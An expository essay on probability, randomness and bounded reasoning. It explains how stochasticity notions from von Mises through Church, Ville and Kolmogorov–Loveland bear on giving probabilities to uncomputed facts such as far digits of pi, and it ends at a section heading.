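# Resource-bounded stochasticity as a test of when a fixed but uncomputed fact may be given a probability

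## Why a fixed fact might be given a probability

Some statements are already true or false, and a long enough calculation would settle them, yet people who have not done the calculation talk about how likely they are to be true. Resource-bounded stochasticity, a notion from the mathematics of randomness, is one proposed test of when people are entitled to do this. An infinite sequence of zeros and ones has this property, relative to a limit on computing power, if no procedure within that limit can pick out an endless series of entries in which ones appear more or less often than in the whole sequence. The procedure must decide whether to pick each entry before seeing it.

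Suppose someone sells ten tickets on the 10^100th decimal digit of pi, one for each possible digit, and the winning ticket pays $10. A dollar seems about the right price for the ticket marked 7. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, considers the same digit and adds that someone who knew only that it was odd would spread the probability evenly over 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Yet this digit is as fixed as the first. The buyer is a bounded reasoner, a person or program that must answer before it could finish the computation that would settle the question. The bet is on an uncomputed fact, a statement whose truth is fixed and computable in principle, but which the reasoner has not computed.

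### Logical omniscience

Bayesian theory, the usual account of rational belief, does not allow the dollar price. It treats degrees of belief as probabilities, and a law of probability makes B at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this law to a nearer digit of pi. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit is a 7. If φ is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, since a mathematical truth follows from anything, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation. A perfect Bayesian must therefore give φ a probability of either 1 or 0. This argument assumes that the reasoner knows every consequence of what it knows, which philosophers call logical omniscience.

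So one of the ten tickets is worth $10, the other nine are worth nothing, and the only way to comply with the theory is to find out which ticket is worth $10. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, a reprint of a 1967 paper) starts from a remark on this by the statistician Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory. Savage observed that someone who had to risk money on a remote digit of pi would need to compute it to comply fully, even if the computing cost more than the prize.

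If the computation costs $500 and the ticket pays $10, a sensible person would not compute the digit. The theory cannot express that judgement because it ignores the cost of computing. A reasoner who already gives probability 1 to every mathematical truth gains nothing by calculating, even if calculating is free. Artificial agents face the same difficulty. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out that an artificial agent is smaller than the world it belongs to and cannot hold a full model of it, and they list uncertainty about logic among the open problems for such agents.

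A common defence of the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. A seller who charges a dollar for each ticket seems open to one, but only if the customer knows which ticket will win. Such a customer would buy only that ticket and the seller would lose $9, a loss that was certain from the start because only one digit is logically possible. A customer with no more computing power than the seller cannot identify the winning ticket, so the seriousness of the threat depends on the opponent's resources. Garrabrant and colleagues later built on this point to develop a method for learning probabilities for mathematical sentences.

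### Early repairs

The British statistician I. J. Good had seen the problem by 1950, and suggested relaxing the requirement of consistency for limited reasoners. Good later used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes through thinking alone, without any new observation. In chess, for example, the rules already determine whether White can force a win from a given position, so for an omniscient player the probability is 0 or 1. A real player might rate White's chances highly after looking four moves ahead and lower after looking six, despite learning nothing new about the outside world. Dynamic probability describes this change well, but doesn't specify what probability the player should assign after looking four moves ahead.

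In the standard axioms, "possible" means logically possible. Hacking changed it to mean possible as far as the person knows. He also did not assume that someone who knows p, and knows that p implies q, has drawn the inference and knows q. With these changes, the law that B is at least as probable as A applies only when the person knows that A implies B.

The weakened axioms allow the dollar price, but they also allow nearly any other. A bettor who knows that exactly one of the ten digits is right needs ten probabilities that add up to 1. Assigning 0.1 to each digit meets this requirement, but so does assigning 0.91 to the digit 9 and 0.01 to each of the others. Garrabrant and colleagues raise this objection to all proposals that suspend the law until somebody proves the implication, since these leave open how to assign probabilities before the proof arrives. They would be suspicious of a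 reasoner who was almost sure, for no reason, that the 10^100th digit was a 9. That suspicion seems reasonable, but nothing in the weakened axioms supports it.

Haim Gaifman's 2004 paper on probabilities for arithmetical statements defines more exactly how consistent a limited reasoner must be. Gaifman's reasoner considers a limited set of sentences, and its probabilities have to be consistent only with deductions that can be made within that set. As the set grows, more implications can be deduced, and the probabilities have to fit them. This gives the limited reasoner's state of belief a rigorous mathematical form, but it constrains the relations among the probabilities far more than their individual values. Savage (1972) had acknowledged the same limit in the original theory. He compared the theory to logic, which requires a person with inconsistent beliefs to revise them but does not specify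 how.

### Ignorance, chance and resistance to prediction

People who give the digit "a one-in-ten chance" may mean that they do not know it, that some random process produces it, or that it is hard to predict. One of these can be true when another is false, and much of the confusion about the subject comes from treating them as the same.

Physical chance belongs to a process in the world. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a person who knows a computer's program in full but may still be uncertain about its output, either because it depends on a coin toss the person did not see or because it is the parity of a digit of pi that the person has not worked out. With enough time, the person could work out the digit by thinking alone, but not how the coin fell. The digit involves no physical chance, because repeating the calculation gives the same result.

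Ignorance is a state of the person, and it doesn't by itself determine a probability. The principle of insufficient reason is the traditional way to assign one. It treats possibilities as equally probable when no argument favours one over another. Savage shows that this can give conflicting answers, using an urn that holds two white balls, two black balls, or one of each. If those three cases are equally probable, the probability of one of each is 1/3. If the four ordered cases (white-white, white-black, black-white and black-black) are equally probable, it is 1/2. Savage declined to choose between the two answers.

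The principle can also give a plainly bad probability in arithmetic. Someone who has never looked at the decimal expansion of 1/7 might give each digit a one-in-ten chance of being in the trillionth place. But the expansion repeats the block 142857 forever, so 0, 3, 6 and 9 never occur. Dividing a trillion by six leaves a remainder of four, so the trillionth digit is the fourth in the block, an 8. This person is as ignorant as the bettor who bought a ticket on pi, but a minute's work would remove this person's ignorance.

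That difference is resistance to prediction, which is a relation between a series of facts and a set of methods. Savage gives another example that isolates it, though he uses it for a different purpose. A person is convinced that a penny always falls heads or always falls tails, but has no idea which. That person may be quite sure that the probability of heads on the first toss is 1/2, yet can predict every later toss after seeing the first. A probability of 1/2 on the first toss therefore does not determine whether the series as a whole resists prediction, which is what matters to anyone who will be betting for long.

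### What a standard has to do

A standard for uncomputed facts has to be relative to resources, because the right price for a ticket depends on what the buyer can compute. A person with a pencil and ten minutes can't work out the 87,653rd digit of pi, but anyone with a laptop can find it in moments and would be foolish to price a ticket on it at a tenth of the payout.

MacFie identifies a problem with applying limits on computing to a single fact. The best possible program just prints the right answer and stops. If the digit is a 7, the program "print 7" is correct and takes almost no time, even if nobody knows it is correct. The limits matter only when one program has to answer a whole class of questions. Whether a single digit may be given a probability therefore has to be judged through a reference sequence, the ordered list of similar facts to which the reasoner assigns it. The reasoner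 has to judge which list to use, and MacFie counts this choice among the sources of subjectivity.

The standard must also yield a useful number. Suppose a forecaster is penalized by the square of the gap between the stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 or 0 (the Brier score). MacFie notes that a forecaster who cares only about the worst case, and cannot solve the problem exactly, will do best to say 1/2 every time. The penalty is then always 0.25, but this answer ignores most of what the forecaster could know. On a long list of claims of the form "this digit is a 7", of which one in ten is true, always saying 1/10 gives a penalty of 0.81 a tenth of the time and 0.01 otherwise, or 0.09 on average.

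Finally, the standard must allow for cases where no probability can be given. Kurt Gödel gave an example of a mathematical proposition whose probability could supposedly be estimated: for every n, at least one digit other than 0 stands between the nth and the n²th digits of pi. Gödel wrote that the probability of this converges toward 1 as one verifies it for larger and larger n. George Boolos, in a commentary that MacFie quotes, wondered whether it made sense to ask at which n the probability would pass 0.999. If the digits behaved like independent random draws, it would pass 0.999 almost at once. About 90 digits lie between the 10th and the 100th, so the chance that all of them are 0 would be around one in 10^90, and later stretches would add next to nothing. But without some justification for treating the digits that way, the right response to Boolos may be that there is no such n.

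Savage would have found a standard built on sequences too restrictive. He complained that theories tying probability to frequency can assign it only to very special events, and not to, say, whether France will become a monarchy within ten years. The complaint is fair, and it applies to this standard too. But there is some merit in giving no probability in such cases, since Savage also conceded that the personal theory implies one can state the probability of a Democratic president to any degree of accuracy, when clearly one can do so only roughly.

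### Sequences, frequencies and running time

We can turn a list of statements into a sequence by writing 1 for each true statement and 0 for each false one. For the statements "the nth decimal digit of pi is a 7", the sequence begins with twelve zeros and then a one. There are 8 ones among the first hundred entries and 95 among the first thousand. In general, if the entries are x1, x2, x3 and so on, the frequency after n entries is (x1 + ... + xn)/n. If these frequencies converge to some value p as n grows, then p is the limiting frequency of the sequence. It is a property of the whole infinite sequence, and changing only the first million entries would not alter it.

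Some simple sequences have no limiting frequency. One example is the sequence of statements "the number n begins with the digit 1". Exactly one in nine of the numbers up to 999 begins with 1. Up to 1,999, the count is 1,111, which is more than half. By 9,999 the share is back to one in nine, and it keeps swinging like this forever. This list alone therefore gives no single probability that a large number begins with 1.

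A limiting frequency, even where it exists, can be a poor guide to betting. The statements "n is even" have truth values 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., with limiting frequency 1/2, yet nobody should accept even odds on whether a particular number is even. A selection rule is a procedure that picks entries from a sequence, deciding on each entry before seeing its value. Taking every second entry is one such rule, and here it leaves only ones. The natural remedy is to require that the frequency stay the same under every selection rule in some class.

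A computable procedure, or algorithm, is a finite list of instructions that a machine could follow without judgement. Some algorithms stop with an answer on every input, while others run for ever on some inputs. An algorithm's running time is the number of elementary steps it takes, usually expressed as a function of the input's length. One can tell whether a number is even from its last digit. One can test whether it is prime by dividing it by every smaller number up to its square root, but for a 40-digit number that means up to 10^20 divisions, which would take about 3,000 years at a billion divisions per second. Faster methods for testing primes run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. For an input of 40 digits, the cube of the length is only 64,000. MacFie follows the usual convention in computer science and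 treats polynomial time as the limit of the feasible. This convention is generous, because it counts an algorithm as feasible even if its steps grow as the hundredth power of the input's length.

### Frege's worry

All of this assumes that a list of mathematical facts can be treated like a series of coin tosses. The German logician Gottlob Frege doubted it. Writing in 1884 against John Stuart Mill's view that the laws of arithmetic are generalisations from experience, Frege held that mathematics is poor ground for induction because, in words that MacFie quotes, it has "none of that uniformity" which makes the method reliable elsewhere. One place or moment is as good as another for a physical experiment, but a number's properties depend on its position in the series. Four and nine are squares, eight is a cube, and three and six are triangular numbers, so what holds of one number may fail of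 the next. Frege suspected that induction instead depends on arithmetic for its foundations.

A pattern that holds for many numbers can fail at the next one. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but at 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 times 41. MacFie puts Frege's point in modern terms, saying that propositions about successive numbers are distinct and distinguishable, so their truth values cannot count as independent draws from a common source. But MacFie thinks a model of bounded reasoning may restore the analogy with other kinds of uncertainty.

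A fixed fact about a number might be given a probability if the numbers need only be uniform in a weaker sense than Frege had in mind. The numbers on a list may differ in many ways, but a bounded reasoner need only consider whether any difference it can detect in time goes with a difference in how often the statements are true. For "n is even", one obviously does. For "the nth digit of pi is a 7", there are endless differences to consider, but each raises a definite question, such as whether sevens are more frequent at square positions than at non-square ones. We must then decide which ways of sorting the positions to admit.

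## 1919 to 1940: frequencies that no selection rule can change

The Austrian mathematician Richard von Mises faced the same decision in 1919, about coin tosses rather than digits. He wanted probability to be the science of long series of repeated events, much as geometry is the science of points and lines. He called an idealised, infinite series of such events a "collective" if it met two conditions. In a series of zeros and ones, the ones must have a limiting frequency p, and they must have the same limiting frequency in every infinite subsequence that a selection rule picks out. The probability of a one in that collective is then p by definition.

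Von Mises took the second condition from the experience of gamblers. In the long run, it makes no difference whether someone bets on every toss, on every seventh toss, or only after four tails in a row (Church's examples in *On the Concept of a Random Sequence*, 1940). Van Lambalgen reports in *Roots of Randomness* (1987) that von Mises compared the principle that such systems fail to the conservation of energy. Both are claims, based on experience, that something is impossible.

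The second condition also makes it possible to price more complicated bets. Suppose a ticket pays only if two successive entries are both ones. A selection rule can pick the entries that come right after a one, so a share p of them are ones. Since a share p of all entries are ones, a share p × p of all entries are ones followed by another one, and the ticket is worth p × p of its prize. Without the condition, this price can be wrong. In the alternating sequence for "n is even", for example, two ones never occur together. If the sevens in pi formed a collective with p = 1/10, a ticket on two successive sevens would be worth a hundredth of its prize.

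### One digit on many lists

Von Mises would not have assigned a probability to the 10^100th digit by itself. "In no case is a probability value attached to a single event," he said in a 1940 lecture, *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*. An event has a probability only as a member of a definite sequence, so he declined to apply the theory to the question of whether Napoleon was a real person or a myth. On this view, the dollar price of the ticket on that digit is shorthand for a frequency in such a sequence.

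One event can belong to many lists, a difficulty philosophers call the reference-class problem. Van Lambalgen gives the example of Rachel, who may or may not die at 40. She belongs to the class of women who smoke heavily and also to the class of people who drive sports cars, and the two classes have different death rates. The problem also arises for digits. The number 10^100 is both a power of ten and a perfect square, so the digit of pi at that position can belong to a list of all the digits, of those at powers of ten, or of those at square positions.

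Von Mises's second condition removes much of this difficulty. A selection rule can pick the square positions, or the powers of ten, without looking at any digit. If the full list is a collective, all of these shorter lists have the same limiting frequency, so it doesn't matter which one the buyer has in mind. By contrast, an insurer has to worry about Rachel's car because drivers of sports cars do not die at the same rate as everyone else.

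The conditions constrain the list as a whole but do not determine which facts belong on it. Adding one entry at the front of an infinite sequence leaves its limiting frequency unchanged, so someone could put the statement about pi at the front of an endless record of whether each throw of a fair die is a six, and give it a probability of 1/6. Grouping digits of pi with other digits of pi requires a judgement that the conditions do not supply.

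The order of the list also matters. Zaffora Blando (2015), in *From von Mises' Impossibility of a Gambling System to Probabilistic Martingales*, discusses this as the reference sequence problem, which comes from the philosopher Alan Hájek. If someone tosses coins in a moving lift, one could list the tosses by time or by height, and the two limits need not agree. Similarly, the statements "n is even" have limiting frequency 1/2 in their usual order, but taking two odd numbers for every even one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, ...) gives 1/3 for the same statements. A list of unproved conjectures, unlike a sequence of digits, has no natural order.

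Von Mises did not intend his theory to apply to digits. In 1919 he mentioned Émile Borel's work on how often each digit occurs in irrational numbers, and said that it did not matter there whether the second condition held.

### Rules that already contain the answers

Von Mises had not said precisely what counts as a selection rule, and critics soon exploited this. In any sequence with infinitely many ones, the positions of the ones form a set of numbers, say 2, 3, 7, 12 and so on. The rule "pick positions 2, 3, 7, 12, ..." doesn't depend on the value of any entry, yet it picks only ones. The German mathematician Erich Kamke concluded in 1933 that the only collectives are trivial ones, where p is 0 or 1. Explicitly requiring the decision about entry n to depend only on n and the earlier entries doesn't solve the problem. As Church showed, a mathematical function of the earlier entries can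 have the positions of the ones built in, whatever the values of those entries.

Von Mises dismissed this because selecting the positions of the ones uses the outcomes. That seems a good reply for coin tosses, since nobody could write down such a rule before the coin falls. It is much weaker for the digits of pi, because the positions of the sevens are already fixed and a short program can list them.

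Abraham Wald, a mathematician in Vienna, showed in 1936 and 1937 that collectives exist if the rules are limited to a countable set, one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Suppose a coin is tossed forever, with probability p of a one on each toss. The tosses that any one rule picks are themselves tosses of the same coin, so the probability that their frequency of ones fails to approach p is zero. Countably many zeros add up to zero, so almost every sequence of tosses satisfies von Mises's conditions for all the rules at once. This argument fails if every function counts as a rule, because there are uncountably many functions.

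Wald also had a way to build such sequences. Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, in *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness* (2009), explain it for a finite set of rules. Suppose there are two. Rule A picks the odd positions and rule B picks every entry that comes straight after a one. At each position, check which rules would pick the next entry: both, only A, only B, or neither. For each of these four cases, keep a separate alternation of 1, 0, 1, 0, and write down whichever value is due. The result is

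1 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 ...

with the same eight entries repeating forever. Half the entries are ones. In each block rule A picks 1, 1, 0, 0 and rule B also picks 1, 1, 0, 0, so neither finds any bias. Yet anyone who notices the repetition can predict every entry.

This sequence is a collective only relative to two weak selection rules. Von Mises accepted that kind of relativity because any particular calculation uses only a few rules, and one need only assume that those rules leave the sequence's frequencies unchanged. That assumption is less safe for a bettor, because the opponent chooses the rules.

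### Church's definition

Wald had suggested using all the rules that can be written down in some formal language. The American logician Alonzo Church objected that the choice of language was arbitrary. In 1940 he proposed using the computable rules, for which several mathematicians had just found equivalent definitions. He argued that a roulette player cannot use a system that exists only as an abstract function, or one that is explicitly defined but that the player has no way to calculate.

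In modern terms, a selection rule is a function s that takes the entries so far and returns "pick" or "skip". Given a sequence x = x1, x2, x3, ..., it picks xn exactly when s(x1, ..., xn−1) = pick. The rule can depend on the position n, because the number of earlier entries is n − 1. The notation s[x] means the subsequence of picked entries.

- x is **Church stochastic** with frequency p if, for every total computable s for which s[x] is infinite, the share of ones in s[x] approaches p. "Total" means that s returns an answer on every finite string.
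- x is **Mises–Wald–Church stochastic** with frequency p if the same holds for every partial computable s, meaning one that may run forever on some strings. Such a rule counts against x only if it returns an answer at every point along x.

The rule that selects every term is total, so both definitions also require the whole sequence to have frequency p. Every total rule is also a partial rule, so the second definition is at least as strict as the first. Zaffora Blando describes the second as the stronger of the two.

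Von Mises gave an example of a rule that uses both positions and earlier entries. It picks the first entry. After that, it picks the entry at a prime position if the previous entry was 0, and the entry at any other position if the previous entry was 1. On the string 1100101101 it behaves as follows.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
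| Entry | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Decision | pick | skip | skip | skip | pick | pick | pick | pick | pick | skip |

At position 5, for instance, the rule picks the fifth entry because 5 is prime and the fourth entry was 0. This choice doesn't depend on the fifth entry itself, which is a 1. The picked entries are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. Four of the six are ones, compared with six of the ten in the whole string. A gap like this in a short string proves nothing, because both definitions concern only what happens in the limit.

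### Why no computable sequence passes

Church's definition cannot be used directly for the digits of pi, because if a program can compute a sequence that contains infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, then that sequence is not Church stochastic for any p.

To prove this, let P be a program that computes xn from n. Define a selection rule that, after seeing n − 1 entries, ignores them, runs P on n, and picks the next entry if P returns 1. This rule is computable, and it is total because P always halts. Since there are infinitely many ones, the rule picks an infinite subsequence consisting only of ones, so their frequency is 1. A second rule, which picks the next entry if P returns 0, gives a subsequence in which the frequency of ones is 0. Both frequencies would have to equal p, which is impossible. The only computable sequences this argument does not rule out are those that are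 eventually all zeros or all ones.

These rules obey the requirement to decide before seeing the entry, because they calculate it instead. Von Mises argued informally in 1919 that no formula could specify a collective, and Church mentions in passing that the computable case is clear. They considered this a merit of the theory, since a predictable sequence should not count as random, but it is a serious defect for someone buying tickets on pi. An uncomputed fact is by definition one that a computation could settle. If one program can settle every fact in a reference sequence, that sequence fails the test, so Church's standard never justifies the dollar price.

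Several authors, among them the philosophers Hans Reichenbach and Karl Popper, had already proposed a much weaker standard, which admits only rules that look for a fixed pattern in the last few entries, such as "pick whatever follows 001". Some computable sequences pass all tests of this kind. Vitányi's *Randomness* cites the one that David Champernowne found by writing the whole numbers in order: 1234567891011121314... Each digit has limiting frequency 1/10, and every block of digits occurs as often as it would in random draws. But rules that only look for patterns are too weak to represent what a person can calculate by hand. It would be unreasonable to give each possible value of the trillionth digit a probability of 1/10, because a minute of arithmetic settles which digit it is. The numbers with ten digits or fewer take up the first 98,888,888,889 places, and the next numbers have eleven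 digits each. Dividing the remaining places by 11 shows that the trillionth digit is the second digit of 91,919,191,919, which is a 1.

The bounded reasoner falls between these two standards. Church's rule for pi would have to compute 10^100 digits before it could decide about the ticket, and nobody can run it that far. Church's definition allows the rule anyway, because a function counts as computable however much time and tape the machine needs. But his own argument about the roulette player applies here too, because a system that takes longer than the age of the universe to calculate is as useless to the player as one that nobody can calculate at all.

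Church came close to the remedy in his last paragraph, where he suggested studying a smaller class of rules, the primitive recursive ones. Roughly, these are programs in which the maximum number of repetitions of each loop is set before the loop starts. A program can list all of them, whereas no program can list exactly the total computable rules. Wald's construction therefore works for the smaller class and produces a computable sequence whose frequencies no primitive recursive rule can change. So a sequence can be computable and still resist every rule in a wide class, as long as those rules are too weak to compute it. Primitive recursive rules are still far too powerful for a ticket on pi, because they can compute pi's digits. Limits on running time, which came later, are much tighter.

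### Ville's objection

Meanwhile the French mathematician Jean Ville had found a different fault, which affects any version of the theory. He announced it in 1936 and published the proof in 1939. For any countable set of selection rules, there is a sequence in which ones have a frequency of 1/2 among the entries picked by each rule that picks infinitely many, but in which at least half of the first n entries are ones for every n.

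In the repeating sequence above, for example, the running share of ones is 1, 1, 1, 3/4, 3/5, 2/3, 4/7, 1/2, and it never drops below one half after that. This is because each of the four alternations starts with a one, so zeros never outnumber ones in any of them. Bienvenu and colleagues point out that this always happens with Wald's construction. In fair coin tosses, by contrast, the majority switches between ones and zeros infinitely often with probability one.

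The French mathematician Maurice Fréchet used Ville's result against von Mises at a conference in Geneva in 1937. Wald complained that critics who had once accused the theory of excluding too many sequences now accused it of excluding too few. Von Mises replied that he accepted the theorem but did not consider it an objection. Van Lambalgen largely sides with him, arguing that von Mises used infinite sequences only as a convenient way to reason about long finite ones, and never claimed that they would share every property of coin tosses. Zaffora Blando accepts this defence but adds that von Mises's notion is then not an adequate account of unpredictability. Anyone who takes bets on uncomputed facts needs unpredictability, so Ville's objection matters for that purpose, and how much it matters depends on how much money an opponent could make.

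### Betting with varying stakes

Ville's own remedy was to consider gamblers who choose how much to bet as well as when. Let m(w) be a gambler's capital after the entries in the string w. If the bets are at even odds, then

m(w) = (m(w0) + m(w1)) / 2,

where w0 and w1 are w followed by a 0 or a 1. A gambler with $10 who stakes $2 on a one will have either $12 or $8, and the average is $10. Ville called a function with this property a martingale, and the gambler may not go into debt, so m is never negative. For tickets that cost a share p of the prize, the corresponding equation is m(w) = p·m(w1) + (1 − p)·m(w0). Ville proved that for any property that has probability zero under fair tossing, some martingale grows without limit on every sequence with that property. Selection rules cannot do this, and the later definition of Martin-Löf randomness is closer to Ville's idea than to von Mises's.

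A gambler can make money on Ville's sequence by starting with $1 and betting $1 on a one every time. The capital is always $1 plus the lead of ones over zeros, and since the lead is never negative, the gambler never goes broke. Zaffora Blando considers two cases. Either the lead eventually grows beyond every bound, and the gambler's capital with it, or the lead keeps returning to some lowest level. In the second case, the entry after each return must be a one, since a zero would take the lead lower, so a gambler who knows the level can win without risk by betting only on those entries. But a computable selection rule could also pick those entries, and it would select only ones. So if the sequence is Church stochastic, only the first case is possible. The gambler's profit then grows without limit, but the average profit per bet approaches zero because the share of ones approaches one half.

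A bias that a selection rule can find is worth far more. Suppose 60% of the picked entries are ones, and a gambler stakes 20% of current capital on a one each time. A win multiplies the capital by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. After 1,000 bets with 600 wins, the capital has grown by a factor of

1.2^600 × 0.8^400 ≈ 2^29,

which turns $1 into about $556 million. Staking $1 each time would have earned $200. For a share q of ones, the fraction that gives the fastest growth is 2q − 1, which is 20% here. Larger stakes can be ruinous. Staking half the capital each time on the same 1,000 entries would shrink it by a factor of about 2^49.

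The same calculation works if the frequency never settles down. If the share of ones among the picked entries keeps returning to 60% or more, then at each return the capital is at least 2^(0.029k) times the original, where k is the number of bets so far. A gambler who does not know how large the bias is, or whether it favours ones or zeros, can divide the starting dollar among several accounts, each betting on a different guess. Bienvenu and colleagues describe this method of combining martingales. The total is never less than the balance of the best account, which starts with ten cents if there are ten equal accounts.

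Exponential winnings also require a bias of this kind. Suppose a gambler follows a computable strategy on a Church stochastic sequence with frequency 1/2. We can group the bets by which side the gambler backs and by the fraction of capital at stake: under 1%, from 1% to 2%, and so on. The strategy fixes both before the entry appears, so a selection rule could pick out any one group. The gambler therefore wins half the bets in the long run in any group with infinitely many bets. A win and a loss at the same fraction f multiply the capital by (1 + f)(1 − f) = 1 − f², which is less than 1. Stakes within a group can differ by up to one percentage point, so the capital may still grow if the larger stakes happen to fall on the wins, but by no more than half a percent per bet. Finer groups bring this bound as close to zero as one likes, so the capital cannot keep growing at any fixed exponential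 rate.

A bettor who prices tickets by Church's standard and ignores Ville's objection therefore risks only losses that grow more slowly than any exponential, at least against opponents who use computable strategies and bet on the entries in order. Such losses can still grow fast. Suppose the probability that a coin gives a one on toss n is 1/2 + 1/(2n^(1/4)), which is 55% on the 10,000th toss and about 51.6% on the millionth. Because the bias fades to nothing, with probability one every computable rule that picks infinitely many tosses finds a frequency of 1/2. But a gambler who knows how the bias fades can stake the best fraction of their capital each time, and the capital will grow roughly as e^√n. After 10,000 tosses it will be around 10^43 times the starting amount, compared with 10^87 for a constant 60% bias. Losses are much smaller with fixed stakes. A bettor who took one $1 bet on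 each toss would lose an average of about 13 cents per bet over the first 10,000 tosses, and about 4 cents per bet over the first million.

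## From 1963: rules that read the sequence in any order

Every selection rule so far starts at the first entry and works forward. But a person working through a list of statements can settle an easy one far down the list and then use the answer when betting on a harder one near the top. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov allowed for this in *On tables of random numbers* (1963), which also used only finite sequences.

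Kolmogorov had written the standard axioms of probability thirty years earlier. As Vitányi notes, the axioms let people calculate with probabilities but leave open what a probability is. Muchnik and Semenov write in *On the Role of the Law of Large Numbers* (2003) that Kolmogorov long had two complaints about von Mises's answer. He thought that a limiting frequency was no help in practice, where the number of trials is always finite, and that frequencies in a finite series could not be treated rigorously. He withdrew the second complaint in the 1963 paper but never gave up the first.

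### Finite tables

Muchnik and Semenov picture the table as a row of cards lying face down, each with a 0 or 1 on its face. A rule determines which card to turn over next and, before it is turned, whether to pick it. Both decisions may depend on all the cards already turned. The table is (n, ε)-random for a set of rules if, whenever one of the rules picks at least n cards, the share of zeros among the picked cards differs from 1/2 by less than ε.

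Kolmogorov's theorem concerns the number of rules. If n is at least 1/ε⁴, then for every set of fewer than

e^(2nε²(1 − ε))

rules there is an (n, ε)-random table, of any length one likes. The proof fills the table by tossing a fair coin. The cards that a rule picks are then fair tosses too, whatever order it turns them in, because it commits to each card before the card is visible. One rule therefore has only a tiny probability of finding a large imbalance among n or more cards. Multiplying that probability by the number of rules gives a bound on the probability that any of them finds one. If the bound is below 1, at least one table must pass.

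For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives e^18, or about 66 million rules. The theorem as Muchnik and Semenov state it does not cover this case, since 1/ε⁴ is 10,000, but the earlier betting calculation does. A gambler who stakes 20% of current capital on a one each time multiplies the starting dollar by at least 556 million if the rule picks 1,000 cards or more and at least 60% of them are ones. Against a fair coin, the average final capital is still one dollar, so the probability of this is at most 1 in 556 million. The same holds for 60% zeros. One rule therefore spoils a random table with a probability of at most 1 in 278 million, and any set of fewer than 278 million rules leaves some table unspoiled.

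Fewer than 269 million programs fit into 27 bits. So whatever programming language people agree on beforehand, some table resists every rule that fits into 27 bits.

Kolmogorov also showed that about 2^(4nε) rules can be enough to defeat every table. This left a wide gap between his two bounds, whose exponents differ by a factor of nearly 150 at ε = 0.01. Semenov and Muchnik's *An Improvement of Kolmogorov's Estimates Related to Random Number Generators* (2003) closed the gap by showing that the first bound is nearly the best possible. For a table of 10 million cards, with n = 100,000 and ε = 0.1, every set of fewer than e^1800 rules has a good table, but some set of fewer than e^2223 rules has none. The rules in that second set name their cards in advance, so letting rules adapt to the cards already face up makes little difference to the count.

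These results give a finite standard with explicit numbers, which a seller of a finite number of tickets needs. But they limit the number of rules or the length of their programs, and tickets on pi need a limit on running time, because a short program can compute pi and pick out the sevens.

### Reading an infinite sequence out of order

In 1966, the American logician Donald Loveland studied rules of this kind for infinite sequences. A Kolmogorov–Loveland selection rule consists of two functions of the entries read so far. One gives the next position to read, which must be new, and the other determines whether to pick the entry there. A sequence is **Kolmogorov–Loveland stochastic** with frequency p if ones have limiting frequency p in every infinite subsequence that a computable rule of this kind picks from it. Merkle, Miller and colleagues report in *Kolmogorov-Loveland Randomness and Stochasticity*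 (2005) that the definition is equivalent whether or not the rules may run forever on some inputs.

A sequence built in stages shows what a rule can detect when it may read entries in any order. Stage k begins with the result of a fair coin toss, called the "key". The next 4k³ entries each match the key with probability 1/2 + 1/(2k). At stage 10, for instance, 4,000 entries follow the key, and each has a 55% chance of matching it.

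A rule that reads in order has already read the key when it reaches these entries. This helps less and less as the bias fades, so with probability one, every computable in-order rule that picks infinitely many entries picks ones with limiting frequency 1/2. A rule that reads out of order can first read the 4,000 entries, without picking any, to check which value is in the majority. The chance that the majority value differs from the key is at most about one in 500 million. If the majority are ones, the rule then picks the key. With probability one, all but finitely many of the entries it picks over the whole sequence are ones.

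So the sequence is Mises–Wald–Church stochastic but not Kolmogorov–Loveland stochastic. Each of the 4,000 hints is weak evidence, but together they nearly settle one fact. Something similar can happen with mathematical statements, when many quick calculations each give weak evidence about the result of a long one.

Ville's objection still holds when rules can read the sequence out of order. In the earlier example of a coin whose bias towards ones shrinks to zero, the tosses are independent, so later ones carry no information about earlier ones. Merkle and colleagues cite a theorem which implies that the resulting sequence is Kolmogorov–Loveland stochastic with probability one. Yet a gambler who knows how the bias shrinks still gets rich by betting on the sequence.

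### Rearranged lists and sub-lists

A short program can rearrange the sequence of keys and hints by moving each key to the end of its stage. A rule that reads the entries in order then reaches each stage's hints before its key and can pick out the keys that are ones, so the rearranged sequence is not even Mises–Wald–Church stochastic. Rearranging the entries changes whether the sequence is stochastic in this sense, although the facts on the list are the same.

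Merkle (2003), in *The Kolmogorov-Loveland stochastic sequences are not closed under selecting subsequences*, obtains this loss under reordering as a corollary of a more surprising theorem. The theorem states that a computable rule that reads in order can select, from some Kolmogorov–Loveland stochastic sequence, a subsequence that is not Kolmogorov–Loveland stochastic.

This cannot happen if all rules read in order, because applying one such rule to the output of another gives another in-order rule. Out-of-order rules do not combine in this way. Suppose a customer wants to look at the millionth entry of the sub-list before betting on its first. Given the sub-list alone, the customer can ask for that entry directly. On the full list, the customer may have to read everything before that entry to find it, because the rule that made the sub-list used the earlier entries to decide what to pick.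 By then the first entry has been revealed, and the customer can no longer bet on it. A bookmaker who prints the sub-list separately therefore gives customers information they could not have used on the full list.

The sub-list keeps its limiting frequency, and the price of a ticket on it is still right for customers who take the entries in order. But von Mises's calculus consists of deriving new collectives from old ones, as Vitányi explains, and under this definition a derived list may fail the standard that the original met.

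### Compressibility

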